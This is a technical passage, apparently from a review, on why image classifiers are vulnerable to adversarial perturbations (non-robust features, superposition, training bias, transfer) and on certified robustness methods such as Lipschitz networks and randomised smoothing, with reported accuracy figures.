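Ilyas and colleagues tested which is closer to the truth for photographs. They took each training image, chose a target class, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then changed the label to the target class, so a picture that still looks like a dog to a person might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

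| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, one fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Fixed targets gave the lower score, 43.7%, but the more striking result. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. To reach 43.7%, the network must have relied on the perturbations, which must contain patterns that also occur in real cats. Overfitting by the first network can't explain this, because patterns peculiar to that network would not help a second one classify new photographs.

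In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images was accurate on the original test set and had substantial robust accuracy. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. This method still depends on adversarial training, because the adversarially trained network had in effect already selected the robust patterns. But both sets of images had the same number of pixels, so the number of input coordinates can't explain why only one set produced a robust network.

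### Objections to the feature experiments

Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations might also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. Goh estimated that this effect could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. It does not explain the result with fixed targets well, because there the robust features mostly point to the wrong class.

The relabelling experiment shows that many adversarial perturbations contain real patterns, but it does not show that all of them do. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and they credit Nakkiran, Goh and several others with replicating and extending their experiments. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls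 examples that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent 100 features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause little interference when few features are active, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's measured value by 0.5, ten times the effect of raising the target itself by 0.05. Small changes to many pixels add up in the same way in a linear classifier.

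Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active in the data, since networks store more features when each is active less often. These networks don't classify anything, so vulnerability here means how much an adversarial input increases the reconstruction error. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where pairs of features shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

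Because Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition in a real image classifier, they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations using a few features at a time, on ResNet18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whatever caused the reduction in directions.

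A follow-up, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), tests classification directly. A network with a narrow hidden layer received separate pieces of evidence for each class and was trained to name the class with the largest total. Because the totals define the correct answer, the researchers could check whether an attack had changed that answer. The table gives robust accuracy at an attack budget of 0.2.

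| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes also increases along a row, which could make the task harder, but this can't be the whole explanation because robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two units and 87.2% with ten classes in five. With as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example that left the true class unchanged.

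These networks have no ReLU units, so they can't fold, but their narrow layer merges inputs because its rank is low. With one unit per class, the layer can merge only inputs whose totals are the same, which is harmless. With fewer units than classes, it has to merge some inputs whose totals differ, including some from different classes. This is the best experimental support for the claim that merging makes networks brittle, but it covers only tiny networks and doesn't test folding by ReLU layers.

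The researchers also report that attacks matched the direction their theory predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the predicted direction is the steepest direction of a linear network, and the linear explanation therefore predicts the same match.

In image classifiers, the width of the narrow layer made little difference to robustness. Stevinson and colleagues put such a layer before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Robust accuracy at 2/255 was 11.5% with two units and 13.8% with ten, although accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. With two units, the overlaps between classes strongly predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten units, the correlation was only 0.16.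 Superposition in the last layer therefore affects how an attack works, but removing most of it leaves the network almost as brittle. Superposition in earlier layers might still matter, but nobody has yet varied it there. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for brittleness, not that it is necessary.

### Training that finds the brittle network

Sometimes a robust network fits the data perfectly and training still finds a brittle one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give a simple example of how this can happen. There are d training inputs, each with a different coordinate equal to √d and all others equal to 0. Half have the label 1 and half −1. If yⱼ is the label of the input whose jth coordinate is √d, both of these networks output exactly the right label for every training input:

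f(x) = Σ yⱼ · ReLU(2xⱼ/√d − 1)

g(x) = Σ yⱼ · ReLU(xⱼ/√d)

In f, each unit stays at zero until its coordinate exceeds √d/2, so an attacker needs a perturbation of L2 length at least √d/2. In g, every unit responds to any increase in its coordinate. An attacker can cancel the output by raising each coordinate that belongs to the opposite class by 2/√d, which gives a perturbation of length √2 for any d. With 3,072 coordinates, an attack on f needs a length of at least about 27.7, while a perturbation of about 1.4 brings g to its decision boundary.

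The weights in g are half as large as those in f, and g needs no biases. This matters because gradient training with the usual loss tends towards networks that fit the data with small weights. For a linear classifier whose outputs on the data are fixed, smaller weights mean a decision boundary farther from the data. A network with a hidden layer can have small weights and still have a boundary close to the data.

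Vardi and colleagues prove that this happens for two-layer ReLU networks of any width when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, the classes are reasonably balanced, and the number of inputs, m, is small compared with the number of dimensions, d. If training reaches a low enough loss and continues indefinitely in very small steps, a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m) changes how the network classifies every training input. In their experiments, the effect persisted with far more inputs than the theorem covers, and widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units hardly changed it.

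The labels in those experiments were random, so no feature could predict the label of a new input. Networks can therefore be brittle on their training data even when the data contain none of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extend the theory to new inputs. Their data form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. Training finds a network that classifies new points well but is brittle, even though a robust network exists. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in a similar setting that each hidden unit learns roughly the average of the cluster centres in one class. With k clusters in d dimensions, the perturbation needed to change the network's answer is on the order of √(d/k), compared with √d for the best network.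 If the network instead learns to identify each input's cluster, and its answers are then grouped into two classes, its robustness is close to the best possible. They report that more detailed labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the topological claim, because robustness falls as the number of clusters rises. But the same clusters allow a robust network when the labels are more detailed, so the number of clusters doesn't determine the result. The argument also doesn't seem to depend on the clusters being separate. Joining the clusters of one class with thin threads containing almost no data would make the class a single connected piece, but the averages the network learns should barely change.

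### Whether these explanations compete with geometry

For a linear classifier, the linear and geometric explanations describe the same fact, because the total effect of the small changes reaches |w·x + b| exactly when the input reaches the boundary. The other explanations address why the boundary is so close to the input. Non-robust features can lead training to place it close, since responding steeply to faint patterns improves accuracy. The bias of gradient training can have the same effect even when this doesn't improve accuracy. Superposition helps determine the directions in which the boundary is close.

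The explanations also overlap. In the clustered data, the network learns a direction that averages the cluster centres. This direction predicts the label, but a small perturbation reverses it, so it counts as a non-robust feature, even though each cluster centre is a robust feature on its own. Whether the data or the training is to blame therefore depends partly on definitions.

These explanations differ more clearly about whether robustness must reduce accuracy. In the example with two bell-shaped classes, no amount of data or extra units can remove the loss of accuracy, because x₁ alone is less informative than both coordinates. Ilyas and colleagues note that other datasets with non-robust features allow perfect accuracy and robustness together. If superposition is the main cause, larger networks should lose less accuracy, unless they also store more features, as Stevinson and colleagues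 expect. On the clustered data, robustness requires almost no loss of accuracy, since an accurate and robust network exists but training fails to find it.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design or different training data. High dimension alone does not explain this. Salvatore and colleagues argue that high-dimensional perceptual manifolds come close to every image, but the nearby boundaries of two networks could lie in unrelated directions. A perturbation made for one network would then work no better on the other than random noise, which must be about 55 times as long as the shortest effective perturbation to cross a flat boundary in CIFAR-10 space. Transfer therefore requires networks to be vulnerable in the same directions.

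Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the same adversarial examples fool different networks because each network resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave those images to two shallow networks, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and the RBF network were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time.

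The feature explanation predicts that attacks transfer between networks that learn the same non-robust patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on images they had perturbed and relabelled using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, but Nakkiran's adversarial examples are also consistent with the explanation, since they don't transfer between networks and training on them doesn't enable a network to classify real images.

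In the small networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, how often attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on how similarly the networks arranged their features. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between inputs forced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The theorems about training also predict transfer, but each predicts it between a different set of networks. The perturbation that Vardi and colleagues construct is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it works on every network that training might produce from those inputs. With random labels, a second training set would give an unrelated perturbation. In the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, the perturbation depends only on the distribution, so it should also work on a network trained on a fresh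 sample. The leftover initial weights that Melamed and colleagues studied are random, so attacks that exploit them should not transfer between networks with different starting weights. Real attacks do transfer between networks trained on separate samples, so neither memorised examples nor leftover weights can be their main cause. Patterns common to both samples are a better explanation.

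## What follows for robustness guarantees

Attacks can show that a classifier is brittle, but only a certificate can prove that no perturbation within a stated radius changes its prediction on a given input.

### What a certificate guarantees

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels a dog "airplane", a certificate only proves that the network gives all very similar images the same wrong label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

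How robust a classifier is doesn't determine how easily its robustness can be proved. An exact formula gives the distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary, even when that distance is short and the classifier is therefore brittle. For ReLU networks, deciding exactly whether any perturbation within a budget changes the answer is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A network can therefore be robust without anyone being able to prove it.

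Counts of a decision region's pieces and holes, called Betti numbers, cannot provide the radius for a robustness guarantee. A radius based only on these numbers would be the same for every input in the region. Some of those inputs are arbitrarily close to the boundary, so the radius would have to be zero. Considering only inputs on the data manifold doesn't help, because shrinking the data and the decision regions together by a factor of 1,000 leaves every Betti number unchanged but divides every safe radius by 1,000.

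### Certificates from margins and slopes

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it multiplies the distance between two inputs. If the input changes by δ, the list of class scores changes by at most L‖δ‖ in L2 length. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2 · L‖δ‖, which happens when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the highest score exceeds the next by a margin m, the answer therefore stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

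r = m / (√2 · L).

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but its decision boundary is only about 0.07 away. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant L of 1 has a margin of just 0.34 and a certified radius of about 0.24. Because the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 L, and it can't exceed the distance to the boundary, the ordinary network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or about 103. A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known.

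Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper limit on L, but this limit can be far too high. For a network that folds a line ten times using the two-layer absolute value described earlier, the product is 1,024 although the true constant is 1, so the certified radius is 1,024 times too small. Designers avoid this by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve every length. Some add a training penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, though this gives no strict guarantee. Others compute the weights with a formula that always keeps them within the limit, or use an optimiser that never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices.

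Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, took the last approach. Their activation function replaces some coordinates with their absolute values, so the network can fold its representation at every layer without increasing the distance between any two points. On 400 ImageNet classes, they compared networks of 8 to 128 layers, all with about a billion parameters. Certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 stayed between 28.6% and 30.0%. The deeper networks were also narrower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, but having sixteen times as many folding layers did not visibly reduce certified accuracy.

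Some designs don't allow such a certificate. The attention layers in transformers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so their slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Mistakes in the software can also invalidate a certificate. A common method of estimating a layer's largest stretch approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of one certifier. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that radius.

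### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify any base classifier, even one with an unknown Lipschitz constant. It classifies many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives that label.

Perturbing the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The probability p falls fastest if the base classifier's boundary is a flat plane and the cloud moves straight towards it. That plane is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution function. The winning label keeps a probability above one half until the centre reaches the plane, so the certified L2 radius is

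r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing itself limits slope, because Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for any base classifier. They also give a version of the formula that uses the runner-up class's probability and can give a larger radius.

There is usually no formula for p, so it has to be estimated from samples, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 3.81σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Getting the same label on a million copies would raise the radius only to about 2.2. A much larger radius needs more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image already has an L2 length of about 27.7,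 more than the typical distance between two random images.

### Why smoothing weakens in high dimension

An attacker who can change each of n coordinates by ε can produce a perturbation of L2 length ε√n. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 coordinates, an L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 1.16/55.4, or about 5/255. Guaranteeing robustness to the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 takes an L2 radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 requires p to be about 0.99975. On an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates, an L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an L-infinity radius of less than 1/255.

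No better conversion is possible from σ and p alone. Suppose the base classifier compares the average brightness of an image with a cut-off. Its boundary is a plane, and changing every coordinate by ε in the same direction can move the image ε√n straight towards that boundary. The σ needed to guarantee a fixed L-infinity radius at a fixed p therefore grows in proportion to √n. For a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet and p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

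The dimensional limit on L-infinity guarantees is severe when the label depends on fine detail that noise destroys, and mild when many pixels carry the same information. For example, if an image is enlarged by repeating each pixel in a b × b block, a classifier can average each block to reduce the noise by a factor of b. The noise can then grow in proportion to b without making classification harder, and the L-infinity guarantee stays the same.

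### How far apart the classes are

Robustness can't be guaranteed at a given perturbation budget if images of different classes are too close together. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) measured the smallest L-infinity distance between training images of different classes. The distance was 0.737 for MNIST (a 1 and a 7), 0.318 for Fashion MNIST (a pullover and a coat) and 0.22 for CIFAR-10.

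By the nearest-class argument, some classifier still labels all of these images correctly after any change smaller than half the gap. Half the gap is about 0.37 for MNIST, where a common perturbation budget is 0.3. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.11, or 28/255, which is three and a half times the usual budget.

A nearest-neighbour classifier also has a certificate for each input. If the nearest training image is at distance a and the nearest one with a different label is at distance b, no perturbation smaller than (b − a)/2 changes the answer. For a training image, a is 0, so every CIFAR-10 training image has a certified L-infinity radius of at least 0.11. But the classifier mislabels most new CIFAR-10 photographs. Training images with different labels are therefore far enough apart for robustness at the usual perturbation budgets, and the difficulty is in learning a robust rule that also works on new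 images.

Limiting the slope doesn't exclude such a rule either. Half the difference between an input's distances to the two classes, the function already used to build a robust classifier, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For the closest pair of points from different classes, it certifies the largest radius that any classifier could guarantee. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that certain networks can approximate any function with this limit on its slope. One proof covers ReLU networks in which layers add their input back to their output. These connections overcome the problem that plain ReLU layers with limited weights shrink distances when they fold. The proofs don't guarantee a network of practical size.

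The measured gaps between classes come from finite training sets. Adding images can only shrink these gaps, and some new photographs may be ambiguous or lie close to another class. The measurements prove that a robust classifier exists for the known images, but only make it plausible that one exists for nearly all photographs.

### The cost in parameters and data

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy labels smoothly can take many more parameters than fitting them at all. For N training examples with d coordinates and a network with P parameters, the Lipschitz constant has to be at least on the order of

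√(N · d / P).

If a network has about as many parameters as training examples, the theorem's lower bound on its Lipschitz constant is on the order of √d, where d is the input dimension. Keeping the constant from growing with d takes about N × d parameters, where N is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is roughly 150 million parameters, or about a million if the relevant dimension is the intrinsic one, about 20. Both numbers are rough estimates, because the formula omits constant factors and the theorem assumes a form of concentration of measure that photographs may not satisfy.

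Hu and colleagues found that larger networks generally had higher certified accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide, with about sixteen times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. When they added synthetic images, going from 256 million to 512 million parameters improved certified accuracy at both radii.

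Raising certified accuracy also takes much more data. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points. At that rate, 20 more points would take 16 times as many images. They also cite a network that reached 74% accuracy under attack after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training. Its developers' scaling law predicts that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. These estimates are for current training methods, so a better method could need far less data and computation.

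### Guarantees that rely on the data manifold

Knowing where the data lie can extend a certificate in some directions. Suppose the data lie in a flat subspace, and a classifier first projects every input onto it. Perturbations perpendicular to the subspace then have no effect, however large. If the classifier has a certified radius r within the subspace, the guarantee covers every perturbation whose component along the subspace is shorter than r.

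For CIFAR-10, the 216 main directions hold 95% of the variance. A random perturbation has only about 27% of its length along them, so it could be almost four times as long as r and still be covered by the guarantee. But an attacker who knows about the projection can put the whole perturbation into those 216 directions, so the worst-case radius is still r. The projection also discards the remaining 5% of the variance, which may contain details that the classifier needs.

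Other guarantees cover only changes along the manifold. For instance, a certificate that uses a generator can cover limited changes to the latent vector, such as those that alter the position or slant of a letter. It does not cover ordinary pixel attacks, which move the input off the manifold. In the earlier example of two circles, the tilted classifier could have a perfect certificate for movements along the circles and still misclassify a point pushed just over 0.1 off them.

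Smoothing with more noise along the surface than across it falls between these cases. If the noise has standard deviation σᵢ in direction i, rescaling each direction gives the guarantee

√(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

For p = 0.99, the safe distance is 1.16 in a direction with σᵢ = 0.5 but only 0.023 in one with σᵢ = 0.01, so the guarantee covers only very small attacks across the surface.

The generative defences described earlier instead project each input onto a learned manifold. Suppose the manifold is known exactly and an attacker moves a point x on it by δ. The nearest point on the manifold is at most ‖δ‖ from the perturbed input, so it is at most 2‖δ‖ from x. If the classes are more than 2‖δ‖ apart, the projection returns a point of the right class. The classifier must still be correct at every point of the manifold within 2‖δ‖ of x, because the projection can turn a perturbation that leaves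 the manifold into one along it that is up to twice as large.

A learned manifold weakens the guarantee further. If the manifold passes within η of x, the returned point can be up to 2‖δ‖ + η from x and may not be realistic, for example if it lies on one of the false bridges that Jang and colleagues describe.

### How much of the input space is near a boundary

Some recent work estimates how many inputs are close to a decision boundary instead of certifying them one by one. Lezeau and Lotz (2026), in *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, study networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. They draw a random input around a chosen centre, either uniformly from a ball or from a Gaussian distribution, and divide its distance from the centre by its distance from the boundary. If this ratio exceeds t, a perturbation shorter than 1/t times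 the input's distance from the centre can change the label.

For a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of w sigmoid units and two classes, they prove that the probability of a ratio above t is at most

H · wⁿ / t.

The constant H depends on n and on the first-layer weights, which must be fractions. With ten units and the smallest allowed value of the weight constant, the bound is 60/t for one input and 525,600/t for two, so with two inputs it is uninformative until t exceeds 525,600. With 3,072 inputs and only two units, wⁿ alone is about 10^925, so the bound is uninformative for image classifiers.

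The proof uses a limit on how often a straight line can cross the boundary. For ten units, this limit is 20 crossings with one input and 440 with two. Counting crossings is more useful here than counting pieces or holes, because a single connected region with many winding corridors can have a large boundary, and so many inputs close to that boundary.

Burfitt and colleagues estimate the volume near the boundary by sampling. In one test, they scattered 100,000 random points around the training images, usually within 0.2 per coordinate, and counted how often a single-step attack found the boundary within about 0.002 to 0.003 of a point. This method can underestimate the volume because the attack can miss a nearby boundary. With this many points, sampling error is small and doesn't depend on the dimension. In convolutional networks, the volume was generally smallest at or just before the setting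 with the best test accuracy. The researchers did not compare the volume with robust accuracy.

They use an L-infinity attack to estimate a volume defined by L2 distances. To justify this, they give a formula in which the average ratio of the L2 to the L-infinity distance from a point to a random plane approaches 0.8 in high dimension. But the ratio can't be below 1, because an L2 distance is never shorter than the corresponding L-infinity distance. For CIFAR-10, it should be about 44. The ratio is still nearly constant for a given number of coordinates, so their comparisons between networks on the same dataset are unaffected.

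Having little of the input space near the decision boundary does not guarantee that any particular photograph is safe. Small random noise can almost always leave its label unchanged even though an attacker needs only a tiny perturbation to change it. Lezeau and Lotz's bound also applies to random inputs that look like static, so real photographs could all lie in the small share of space that the bound allows to be near the boundary.

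Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, considers only inputs on the data manifold, which avoids the problem with static. The theory predicts how the vulnerable share of the data grows as the perturbation budget increases by a small amount t. Under strong assumptions about the shape of the vulnerable regions, each one adds a share proportional to t^γ, where

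γ = (m − k) / β.

Here m is the dimension of the data manifold, k is the dimension of the set from which the new vulnerable region grows, and β describes how fast the distance to the boundary rises away from that set. If the distance rises linearly, the region's share grows in proportion to t when it starts from a surface of dimension m − 1, and like t²⁰ when it starts from a single point on a 20-dimensional manifold. A budget can therefore make some inputs vulnerable while the vulnerable share is still practically zero. A certificate for one of those inputs would have to give that input's short distance to the boundary.

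### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives the highest certified accuracies that Hu and colleagues report for their networks. These certificates are deterministic, so the table leaves out randomised smoothing. The last column shows how much every pixel value can change at once within each L2 radius, assuming 150,528 coordinates for ImageNet.

| Dataset | L2 radius | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy | Change to every pixel value |
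|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.65/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1.9/255 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.09/255 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.66/255 |

The certificate in the second row, at 108/255 in L2, also covers every L-infinity perturbation up to 1.9/255, so 55.8% of test images are provably safe from perturbations of that size. The network of Huang, Chen and Lin keeps 91.74% accuracy under attack at 2/255, which is 36 percentage points higher. Part of the difference arises because the L2 certificate also covers large changes to a few pixels, which an L-infinity attacker cannot make.

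A comparison in the same norm gives a smaller gap. Paiton and colleagues searched for adversarial examples against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and found none within an L2 distance of 0.5 for 72% of 100 images. The certified figure is 55.8% at a radius of about 0.42. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and images. Either the search missed adversarial examples, or certificates fall well short of what a robust network can achieve, or both.

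Hardening a network greatly reduces its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. The network certified at a radius of 1 classifies 41.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.0% for the best network without hardening. The best published accuracy under attack is 71.54% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. None of the certified ImageNet figures covers even a change of 1/255 to every pixel value.

Other researchers train networks specifically for L-infinity certificates. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains certifiable ReLU networks using networks that resist attacks but have no certificates. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the best certified accuracies for ReLU networks in its comparison, but its average gain over earlier results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is only 0.37 percentage points. SortNet, a network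 designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, still has higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255.
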